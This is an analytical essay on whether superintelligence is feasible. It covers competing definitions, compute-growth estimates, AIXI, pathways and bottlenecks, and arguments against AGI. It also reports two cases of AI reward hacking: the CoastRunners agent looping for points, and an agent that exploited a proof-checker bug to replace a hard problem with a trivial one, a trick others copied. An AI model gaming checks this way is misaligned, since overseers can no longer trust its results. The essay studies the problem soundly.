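# Whether superintelligence is feasible, and how alignment research on current systems can stay open to it

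## What superintelligence means and what it would take to be feasible

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it. Many writers call it artificial superintelligence (ASI) to distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as capable as a typical person on most intellectual tasks. For decades, the people who studied either idea were mainly philosophers and a small group of computer scientists. Now both ideas are part of business planning. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes human-level AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organizations and discusses what might follow it.

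Alignment research is the work of making AI systems act as people want them to. Much of it deals with current systems, and it is not obvious how far it can or should take account of superintelligence, which may never exist. We can't clearly answer that question, or say whether superintelligence is possible at all, until we settle what would count as superintelligence, and people have defined it in quite different ways.

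### Three definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". By this definition, a machine would not qualify if even one gifted person could keep up with it in a single intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. That argument only requires the machine to surpass people at designing machines. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

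Most writers now use the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which counts an intellect as superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field that people care about. "Virtually every" is looser than Good's "all", since a machine could do worse than people at a few things and still qualify. The definition also leaves open how the intellect works and whether it is conscious, a point that *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human thinking, quotes from Bostrom at length. *Superintelligence 5*, a study guide to the book, summarizes the three ways Bostrom thought an intellect could exceed humans: it might do what a person does but much faster, it might consist of a great many smaller intellects working together, or it might be capable of kinds of thinking that are beyond people in practice, as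 some human thinking is beyond other animals.

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar. They define AGI as AI at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, but their ASI has to outperform whole organizations. They compare it to tens of thousands of well-coordinated, expert-level people, about as many as in an entire specialized research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with only the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat such a group on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time.

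Without that last condition, the standard would keep rising as better tools made people more capable. In the extreme case, the experts could spend their ten years building an ASI and then let it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues also considered a higher bar, on which a system counts as ASI only when adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to the results. They set this aside, partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add no thinking of their own, they would still be needed to put the system to uses that people find worthwhile.

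### Why a superhuman Go program does not count

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. No human can now compete with the best Go programs. AlphaGo is still not a superintelligence on any of the three definitions, because it only plays Go. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) notes that it could not transfer its skill even to similar games. Its successor AlphaZero also mastered chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it did so by playing millions of games against itself, not by generalizing from one game to the next. Some writers, including Bostrom, call such systems "domain-specific" superintelligence, which is a much narrower sense of the word.

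A superhuman score in one field, even a field that people regard as the height of intellect, is weak evidence of ability in another. Bostrom recalls that several experts in the late 1950s thought a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. This was reasonable at the time, since great chess seems to require abstraction, planning and some grasp of the opponent's mind. But a special-purpose algorithm on a fast processor turned out to be enough to play it.

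Current systems are harder to classify than AlphaGo. They work across a very wide range of subjects, and Genewein and colleagues describe them as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Whether a system with such uneven abilities counts as superintelligent depends heavily on the exact wording of the definition, as a few imaginary systems show.

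| Imaginary system | Good | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats everyone at Go, does nothing else | No | No | No |
| Equals the best specialist in every field, but goes no higher | No | Arguable: far above most people, level with the best | No: somewhere between AGI and ASI |
| Far better than any individual at everything, weaker than a whole research field | Yes | Yes | No |
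| Far better than any organization at all but a handful of tasks | No | Yes | Yes |

Two people could agree on every fact about the machines and still disagree about how close superintelligence is. The one who thinks it is close may have the second row in mind, while the one who thinks it is remote may mean a machine that outperforms an entire scientific field.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a further difficulty, which is that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and the party claiming success usually chooses it. The paper is about claims to have reached AGI, but the problem is no easier for claims of superintelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) doubt that humans are general and propose giving up generality as the goal. They would aim instead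 for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can fill in where humans are incapable. This tests what a system can learn to do rather than what it can already do, which seems a real improvement for some purposes, but somebody must still decide which tasks are important.

In what follows, "superintelligence" has roughly Bostrom's sense unless the text names a stricter one.

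### Four claims that people run together

Even with a fixed definition, "superintelligence is feasible" can mean that it is feasible in principle, feasible in practice, likely soon, or likely to arrive abruptly, with only a short interval between AI at about the human level and AI far beyond it. People often switch between these meanings when they argue about feasibility.

Something is feasible in principle if no law of logic, mathematics or physics rules it out. Feasibility in this sense depends on whether there is a limit and where it lies, and test scores have little bearing on that. Genewein and colleagues list many limits: nothing carries information faster than light, erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, and no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever stop running. So no AI could be all-knowing or all-powerful. But superintelligence requires only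 that a machine do far better than people, who are subject to the same laws. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) describes what would have to be true for superintelligence to be impossible even though AGI is possible: for every activity at which machines dominated humans, there would be another at which humans dominated machines, so that the two were equal overall. The paper agrees with Bostrom that this is improbable. Anyone who holds that superintelligence is impossible in principle needs either a reason to expect such a balance or a reason why AGI itself cannot exist.

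Feasibility in practice is a matter of the methods, resources and time that people could really have, and the gap between the two can be enormous. Bostrom gives a small example from automated proof. Take a logical system with five axioms and one rule of inference, and look for proofs by trying every combination. A proof five lines long takes at most 3,125 attempts. A proof fifty lines long takes up to 5<sup>50</sup>, or about 8.9 × 10<sup>34</sup>, which no supercomputer could get through. No law of logic forbids the search, and it is useless all the same. (Better methods find such proofs without trying everything, which is why the failure of one method does not settle the matter either.)

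The evidence that bears on this claim is therefore about engineering and economics: chips, energy, money, training data, and the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Multiplied together, these rates mean that what they call effective compute has grown a little over elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold. Effective compute is an input, and they leave open how much ability each further tenfold increase adds and how long the increases can continue.

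Claims about when superintelligence will arrive rest on extrapolation and expert judgment, and both have a poor record. Good's machine was not built in the twentieth century. Bostrom observes that failed predictions of this kind show that the pioneers underestimated the difficulty, but not how great the difficulty is or that the goal is impossible. Other forecasts have expected progress too late. In 2012, Go programs played at the level of a very strong amateur, and Bostrom's book suggested that they might beat the world champion in about a decade if the recent rate of improvement continued. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

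Abruptness is also a separate question, because superintelligence could arrive suddenly or gradually whether it comes soon or late. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about timing and abruptness separately when they surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013. They first asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer gave even odds by 2040. They then asked how likely it was that, once such machines existed, machines greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow. The median was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Only 170 of the 549 people they approached replied, the numbers are now of historical interest, and "most professions" is a much weaker standard than virtually every field, but asking the two questions separately is still useful. The size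 of past jumps in AI ability bears on abruptness, as does whether AI that helps with AI research speeds up its own improvement.

The stronger claims imply the weaker ones. If superintelligence is coming soon, then it is feasible in practice, and so in principle. A proof that it is impossible in principle would therefore refute the other claims too, but evidence against a stronger claim does not refute the weaker ones. Superintelligence could still be feasible if a predicted date passes without it, or if progress along one route is slow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, makes similar distinctions. It treats as separate assumptions that AI has no ceiling at the human level, that the timeline is uncertain, that progress may accelerate, but that it will be approximately continuous.

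### Value alignment

Value alignment means making AI systems act in keeping with human intentions, interests or values, which can differ. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates two parts of the problem. The technical part is how to encode values or principles in an AI system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative part is which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode.

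An agent trained to play the computer game CoastRunners illustrates the technical part. Its designers rewarded it for points, and it learned to go round in circles collecting them without ever finishing the race. In a sense it followed its instructions, but nobody had intended that result. Aligning a system with a person's intentions instead can still go wrong, because the person may intend something harmful or be badly informed. Gabriel distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices show they want), ideal preferences, interests and values, and an AI system aligned with one of these may conflict with another.

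Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers could solve the technical part of alignment first and leave philosophers to supply the values later. He points to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. This fits naturally with moral theories that tell people to maximize some good, such as happiness, but less well with the idea that individuals have rights that no sum of benefits can override. The method used to build a system may therefore limit which values people can later choose for it.

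Within the normative part, Gabriel distinguishes minimalist from maximalist aims. A minimalist wants to align AI with some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while a maximalist wants to align it with the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. The difference matters for superintelligence because a minimalist can hope to keep a very powerful system safe without first settling what is best for everybody. Gabriel thinks people may eventually need to go further, though, since a safe and reliable system could still fall well short of what they truly want.

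Everything in this account also applies to systems far short of superintelligence. The CoastRunners agent, for example, was a crude program. But one of the technical problems Gabriel lists is how people can evaluate agents whose abilities greatly exceed their own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a human overseer trying to judge how good one of AlphaGo's moves is. In Go, the final score eventually settles the question, but there may be no equivalent for a proposed economic policy or a design for the next AI system.

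### What to do while feasibility is unsettled

Engineers usually make a new technology safe by releasing it in stages, watching for trouble and fixing what goes wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* endorses this for most risks, but not for those that could significantly harm humanity, where the first failure may do too much harm for this approach to be acceptable. It cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, where scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule that out by theoretical analysis.

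Researchers who take precautions on thin evidence may put effort into safeguards that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. The Google DeepMind paper calls this the "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from earlier work, and the problem is acute for superintelligence. Bostrom thinks the stakes are high enough that even a moderately small probability of an intelligence explosion would justify serious study. He may well be right, but researchers would still have to decide what to study, and how, without a superintelligent system to examine.

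Present-focused research, meaning alignment research whose problems and evidence come from systems that exist now, produces results that can be checked. Whether those results would hold for a superintelligence is much less certain, and the distinction between the four claims matters here. If superintelligence is impossible, nothing is lost by concentrating on current systems. If it is feasible but arrives by small steps, each generation of systems gives researchers some evidence about the next. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* justifies its focus on current and near-future abilities this way, by assuming that AI ability does not usually jump by large amounts. If superintelligence arrives abruptly, the systems studied beforehand may be a poor guide to it. The second question is therefore whether research on existing systems can also prepare for an abrupt arrival, without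 first having to establish that one is possible.

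## The case that superintelligence can be built

Most arguments that superintelligence is feasible come down to four steps:

1. Human brains are physical systems, and they produce general intelligence.
2. Other physical systems, including some that people can build, could produce it too.
3. Human ability is not the highest level that such systems can reach.
4. Machines have advantages over brains, and these grow with computing power.

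If all four are right, people could build a machine at about the human level and then improve it or make many copies of it until it far exceeded that level. Few scientists doubt that brains are physical, and it would be odd if nothing could be more intelligent than a three-pound brain. It is harder to show that people can build such a machine in practice.

### Two routes to human-level AI

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's intelligence explosion, gave two arguments that people will eventually create human-level AI.

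One of Chalmers's arguments starts from brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine, because its parts interact according to laws, that people will be able to emulate this machine, and that the emulation will be a human-level AI. Chalmers measures intelligence wholly by behavior here, so the emulation need not be conscious. The argument also doesn't require the brain to work like an ordinary computer. If the brain depends on some unusual quantum process, engineers might be able to build an artificial system that uses the same process. The argument would fail if something nonphysical influenced the brain and nobody could reproduce that influence. Chalmers sees little evidence for such an influence, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

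Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster. One objection is that evolution may have needed enormous luck. Chalmers rules this out by assuming that evolution did it "mechanically and nonmiraculously". That assumption needs evidence, and our own existence is poor evidence for it, because any creatures who wonder how easily evolution produces intelligence must live on a planet where it did so, even if it failed on a trillion others. Evolution does show that a blind physical process can produce intelligence in a finite time, but it is much weaker evidence of how long people should expect to search.

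Emulation and artificial evolution both look remote as practical plans. Developers have had far more success with machine learning, which Chalmers also listed as a possible route. He thought the main obstacle was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

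The choice of route affects whether progress would continue past the human level. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children is a reliable way to create human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve it to produce geniuses. Emulation has a similar weakness, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the brain. But people can usually improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers thinks that even if emulation came first, it would help people find an extendible method, for example by showing how brains work.

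### Whether human ability is a ceiling

Chalmers finds it implausible that humans are already near the upper limit of possible intelligence, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. Human brains are also under constraints that have little to do with thinking, such as having to fit through a birth canal and run on food. Humans could still be at a local peak, where every small change makes things worse even though much better designs exist. Evolution could get stuck there, but human designers might not, since they can try a quite different design without passing through all the bad ones in between.

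Physics does set limits on any superintelligence. One that Genewein and colleagues list is Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this minimum is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough for about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> erasures a second at that minimum.

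Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, because nobody knows which details of its cells matter. A common rough estimate assumes that each of its 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections between nerve cells, passes on about one signal a second. If each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs up to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the chemistry inside the cells also matters, each signal might count as a thousand operations, and the total could be as high as 10<sup>18</sup>.

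These figures are not directly comparable with 7 × 10<sup>21</sup>, because one operation may erase many bits. An ordinary chip, for example, overwrites many intermediate results when it multiplies two numbers. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, 20 watts would allow about 7 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, which is 7,000 times the lower figure for the brain but only seven times the higher one. So the brain may already be fairly efficient for its power supply.

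That wouldn't make it a ceiling, though, because a machine doesn't have to run on 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as 50 million brains. Computers could in principle also avoid many erasures by using reversible operations, which keep enough information to be run backwards. The calculation doesn't show whether anyone can build hardware close to the limit or write software that would make good use of it.

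Genewein and colleagues list other physical limits, including Bremermann's limit on the speed of computation and the Bekenstein bound on how much information a finite region with finite energy can hold. Some of the more ordinary limits would probably matter sooner. An experiment on a living organism takes as long as the organism takes to respond, unless someone can simulate the organism precisely enough. Building things takes time and materials. Measurements have finite precision, so some systems will remain hard to predict however intelligent the predictor is.

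Logic and the theory of computation also set limits. A superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, for instance, because the number of possible games is far too large to search. But chess programs don't need perfect play to beat every human, and good approximations may be enough in many other fields. Genewein and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to get useful predictions from the limits. Nobody can use them to work out, for example, whether a superintelligence could cure ageing.

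### The Legg-Hutter score and AIXI

To say that a machine could be far more intelligent than a person, we need some way of comparing them. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposes a mathematical one. It starts from the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns this into a score:

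Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, which could be a program or a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The sum Σ runs over every environment whose behavior a computer could calculate, including the probabilities of any random events.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. It can never exceed 1.
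- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight that the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

If the shortest programs for two environments are 10 and 20 bits long, their weights are 1/1,024 and about one in a million. An agent that gets half the possible reward in the simpler environment and none in the more complex one then scores 512 times as much as an agent that gets all the reward in the complex one and none in the simple one. This is why Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level. Chess is fairly complex, and Deep Blue could do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would score higher, because it would learn a little in almost every environment.

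AIXI, an imaginary agent Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in, and gives simpler ones higher probability. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which favors the hypotheses that predicted the observation. It then chooses the action that leads to the most reward on average over all the hypotheses, taking into account what it could do and learn later. It therefore explores without being told to, whenever it expects the knowledge to increase its reward.

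AIXI is optimal only on this weighted average, and other agents can beat it in particular environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. AIXI would start out knowing nothing about roads, so an ordinary system built for driving would do much better.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can build AIXI. Finding the shortest program that describes something would require running all the shorter programs, some of which never stop. No general method can identify these in advance, so K is uncomputable, and so is AIXI. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the score is therefore only a theoretical definition, unsuitable for testing real agents directly.

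Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that computable agents can nevertheless come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Later rewards count for less in this score, so almost all of it depends on a finite number of early steps. A program could look up AIXI's action for each of those steps in a table and do anything afterwards. This is far from a practical design, because even with only two possible observations per step, a table for 100 steps would need about 10<sup>30</sup> entries, and someone would have to know what AIXI would do in every case.

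The same paper has a result that complicates using the score as evidence. The length of a program depends on its language, or more exactly on the reference machine chosen to run it. This choice makes little difference for many purposes, but Leike and Hutter showed that it can drastically change how AIXI behaves. With a badly chosen reference machine, AIXI might predict that any departure from some fixed routine will lead to zero reward forever, and so never try anything else. They also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which its score is close to the maximum. If a computer could reproduce a person's behavior, as the emulation argument assumes, then that person's score would also be close to the maximum on some reference machine.

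Such machines are plainly unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. So although the formalism usefully makes the idea of a scale of general intelligence precise, it can't prove that humans are far from the top. The reasons for thinking so have to come from elsewhere.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, draw a more practical lesson. AIXI consists of a very general predictor and a planner that uses its predictions. Training a large neural network to predict huge amounts of varied text looks like a limited approximation of the predictor, and developers can add planning on top. This gives some reason to think that current methods could make substantial progress toward superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe this reasoning as neither complete nor conclusive, which seems right, since current systems still have trouble learning continually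 and planning robustly.

### What machines gain from more computing power

The reasons for expecting machines to go well beyond people are mostly quite concrete. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that increase as computers improve:

- They can take in and produce information very quickly. Current language models can read several books in seconds.
- They can think faster, by doing each step more quickly or doing more steps at once.
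- They can have far larger working memories than people, and memorize far more.
- They can move from one computer to another, including a better one.
- They can make exact copies of themselves, including everything they have learned.
- They can share experience directly, so that many copies can learn from what one of them has done.

People benefit from better computers too, but much less. A scientist takes years to train and can't be copied. Digital systems also have some disadvantages. Analog systems such as brains might use less energy, and watching another agent's experience is sometimes a poor substitute for acting oneself. Genewein and colleagues also discuss Neil Lawrence's suggestion that people form deep abstractions partly because they communicate so slowly. Machines that exchange data much faster might need abstractions less and so not learn to form them.

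Copying and speed could be enough to turn human-level AI into superintelligence, even if no single system became more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues' strict standard for ASI requires it to outdo tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time. Suppose an AI is as good as a human expert and works at human speed. Fifty thousand copies, each running ten times as fast, could do in one year what 50,000 human experts would do in ten. If ten times the computing makes a copy run ten times as fast, this would take 500,000 times as much computing as one copy at human speed, and slightly more would let the copies outdo the experts.

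How long such an increase would take depends on whether effective compute keeps growing at its current rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware multiplies it by 1.5, spending by 2.5 and algorithms by 3.

| What happens | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | Years to grow 500,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 11.25-fold | 32 billion-fold | 5.4 |
| Hardware stops improving | 7.5-fold | 560 million-fold | 6.5 |
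| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 3.4 million-fold | 8.7 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.75-fold | 550,000-fold | 9.9 |
| All three take twice as long to grow by the same factor | 3.35-fold | 180,000-fold | 10.8 |

Spending is the factor most certain to slow down. If it grew 2.5-fold a year for ten years, a company that spends $10 billion now would have to spend about $95 trillion, nearly as much as the whole world produces in a year. But even if spending didn't grow at all, the other two factors would provide a 500,000-fold increase in less than nine years.

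I don't put much weight on the exact numbers. The three factors affect one another, since researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, and a fall in spending would slow that work. Some estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher than threefold, and more capable systems may need much more computing power per copy. A company that could afford to train a human-level system could probably also run many copies of it from the start, which would shorten the wait.

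### Four pathways and what stands in the way

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI: scaling up current methods, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and recursive self-improvement. Developers can follow all of them at once, and progress on one may help with the others. The paper also discusses seven possible bottlenecks, some of which apply mainly to one pathway and others to several.

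**Scaling** means using more computing power, larger models and more data. Performance has improved fairly predictably with scale so far, but brute force alone rarely works, and even chess programs depend on good shortcuts. Developers may run out of high-quality human text later this decade, a likely bottleneck known as the "data wall". Models can generate their own training data, though training on it naively can make them worse. AlphaZero avoided this by using search to find better moves than it would otherwise have played, then learning from those moves. The other main bottleneck is the supply of money, chips and energy. Moving data between chips may also become so slow that adding more chips helps less and less.

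**New algorithms** are much harder to forecast. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that pretraining on human data, followed by fine-tuning, will not be enough even for AGI. Developers are already adding to this recipe, for example by training agents through trial and error and letting models do more computation before they answer. These additions might be enough, but if not, progress would depend on an invention that nobody can yet describe. Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues point out that if AI systems could do the research, little more than a year of growth in effective compute might be enough to multiply their number by 18.

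**Groups of AI systems** might achieve what no single member could, as companies and research institutes do. An AI chief executive could talk to practically every employee, which would remove the need for many layers of management. The main uncertainty is how much a group gains from being large. Human organizations benefit from members with different skills, but a million copies of one system may all make the same mistake. Groups also have to guard against false ideas that spread quickly among members.

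**Recursive self-improvement** would use AI to do AI research. It could produce very fast growth or stall early. Genewein and colleagues see the "evaluation problem" as one of the most plausible practical barriers. AI systems can improve quickly only if they get quick feedback on whether they have improved, and human judges will find this difficult to give once the systems surpass them. Automatic tests can also go wrong. In one experiment the paper describes, a group of agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick, though some protested and tried to alert the organizers. Research that depends on physical experiments or new factories would also slow self-improvement.

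Another bottleneck, the "abstraction barrier", could affect any system trained mainly on human writing. Such a system might be very good at recombining human concepts but unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained only on scientific knowledge from before Newton could reason its way to general relativity. That sounds right, but no single person could have done it either. It took many people more than two centuries, with the help of instruments and experiments. The example may be better evidence that discovery needs contact with the world, which developers could give an AI system, than that the system itself is limited. Genewein and colleagues also think that large groups of such systems might get past the human level even if each member were subject to the barrier.

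Finally, people could decide to slow AI down, through regulation or in response to an accident. This would affect all four pathways, although competition between companies and countries makes a slowdown less likely.

### Whether "intelligence" keeps its meaning

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object that the standard argument that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity uses "intelligence" in two different senses. One premise is that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the "orthogonality thesis", that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise concerns general intelligence of the human kind, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to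 a given goal. If so, the two premises can't be combined.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier has to find good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A chess program is like the soldier, and has no model of anything beyond the board. They suspect that any AI able to step outside its task far enough to threaten humanity would also be able to question its goal.

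Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He finds it hard to think of any part of intelligence that would not serve some goal. An AI that wants only to make paperclips could reflect on its goal, but it would judge any alternative by how many paperclips would result, so it would nearly always keep the goal it had. It might change its goal if, for example, a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise, but even that decision would serve its original goal. Häggström concedes that moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, leaves some of this unsettled.

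Müller and Cannon dispute the danger of superintelligence and accept that it is a realistic prospect. But a similar charge could be made against the case that it can be built, because anyone who moved between different senses of "intelligence" without noticing would have a bad argument. Brains have general intelligence in the full human sense, while the Legg-Hutter score measures success at goals that the environment sets through its rewards. Speed and memory are different again, and Chalmers treats a gain in speed alone as no gain in intelligence.

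I think the case survives if we keep to Bostrom's definition, which is about performance alone. An emulated brain would have all the original's abilities, including the general's ability to see what the problem is, and it would keep them if someone copied it or ran it faster. So "intelligence" means the same thing throughout on at least one route. I'm less certain what speed and copying add. A mediocre mathematician who works a thousand times faster may only produce more mediocre mathematics. Genewein and colleagues leave open how many kinds of problem large groups could solve better than their members.

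A further difficulty is that developers train machine learning systems on tasks that somebody has already defined. Only evidence about actual systems can show whether this also teaches them to recognize which problems are worth solving. A system that never learned to do so might be superhuman at every task it was given and still fall short of Bostrom's definition.

### From possible to buildable

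Most of these arguments support feasibility in principle much more than feasibility in practice. The emulation argument makes it likely that a machine could think as well as a person, but it doesn't include a method for scanning and simulating a brain. The Landauer calculation shows that energy need not be the obstacle. The gap between principle and practice is particularly clear for AIXI, which has a complete mathematical definition but can never be built.

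Chalmers qualifies his conclusion with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as war, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He thought a lack of motivation was the most likely defeater. The qualification is reasonable, but Chalmers concedes that it is often unclear whether a lack of resources prevents people from using a capacity or means that they never had it. If superintelligence needed a hundred times more energy than the world could supply, it would be misleading to call it buildable and treat the shortage as a defeater.

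The practical case therefore depends mostly on machine learning, and on whether computing power and algorithms keep improving for long enough. Having several pathways helps, because a failure on one would not rule out the others. But scaling, large groups and automated research all need enormous amounts of computing, so all three would slow down if investors lost confidence or governments restricted the supply of chips.

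## The case that superintelligence cannot be built

If machines can never equal people, they can't far exceed them in virtually every field, so any proof that AGI is impossible would also rule out superintelligence. Two arguments of this kind are the most developed. The first, based on the physics of complex systems, is that nobody could ever write a program with human intelligence. The second, based on the theory of computation, is that such a program may exist but nobody could find it by machine learning.

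### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the mathematician Landgrebe and the philosopher Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. They reason that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and central nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. In October 2026 they defended the argument against its critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

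Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" in a technical sense, contrasting complex systems with logic systems, whose behavior people can capture in explicit equations. A jet engine has thousands of parts, which makes it complicated but not complex. In a complex system, such as any organism, the parts keep changing how they affect one another, a flow of energy keeps the system out of equilibrium, its behavior depends on context, and the range of states open to it is unstable.

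Landgrebe and Smith then argue that computers execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so no amount of computation will reproduce what a system does if nobody can construct an adequate model of it. They are strict materialists, and their argument doesn't appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics. They also accept that partial models exist. A large language model, for example, is a partial model of language that gets syntax mostly right. But they think intelligence requires the whole system to be working, and they point out how badly people think when drugs or disease disturb only some of the brain's processes.

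### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

The formal core of the argument is a property called ergodicity. Roll one die 6,000 times, or roll 6,000 dice once each, and the average will be about 3.5 either way. A process is ergodic when the average over one long history matches the average over all possible cases. In symbols, let *T* be the rule that moves a system from one state to the next, *x* its starting state and *f* the quantity that someone measures. If the system is ergodic, then for almost every starting state

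(1/n) Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>n−1</sup> f(T<sup>k</sup>x) → E[f] as n → ∞

The left side is the average over the first *n* steps of one history, and E[f] is the average over all states, weighted by probability. A process is non-ergodic with respect to a quantity if the average over one history never converges, or converges to something other than E[f].

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player bets everything on every round of a game, and each round multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a player who keeps going will have about as many bad rounds as good ones, and one of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round. A typical player therefore loses about 5% a round.

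Suppose four players start with $100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of two rounds. They end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, the expected average is about $13,150 because a few players win enormous amounts, while the median player has 52 cents and about 86% of players have less than they started with.

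Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples. That average is a good estimate of the error on new cases only if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so new situations will keep falling outside the training distribution. If they are right, low training error does not guarantee low error on future cases. They make the same objection to high benchmark scores.

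A simple program could handle this gamble by staking a quarter of its wealth on each round and keeping the rest. A good round would then multiply its wealth by 1.125 and a bad one by 0.9. One of each multiplies it by 1.0125, a gain of about 0.6% a round, and after 100 rounds the median result is $186 instead of 52 cents. So even a very simple program can handle some non-ergodic processes.

This point is limited because whoever writes the program knows the odds, which never change. Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the example does not generalize to real complex systems. An investor in a real market doesn't know the odds and may change them by investing, and a war could unexpectedly change the rules.

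But the gamble exposes a gap in Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning. Wealth in this game is non-ergodic even though every round draws from the same distribution, so non-ergodicity is not the same as a changing distribution. It is the changing distribution that removes the statistical guarantee, and they don't show that non-ergodicity implies one.

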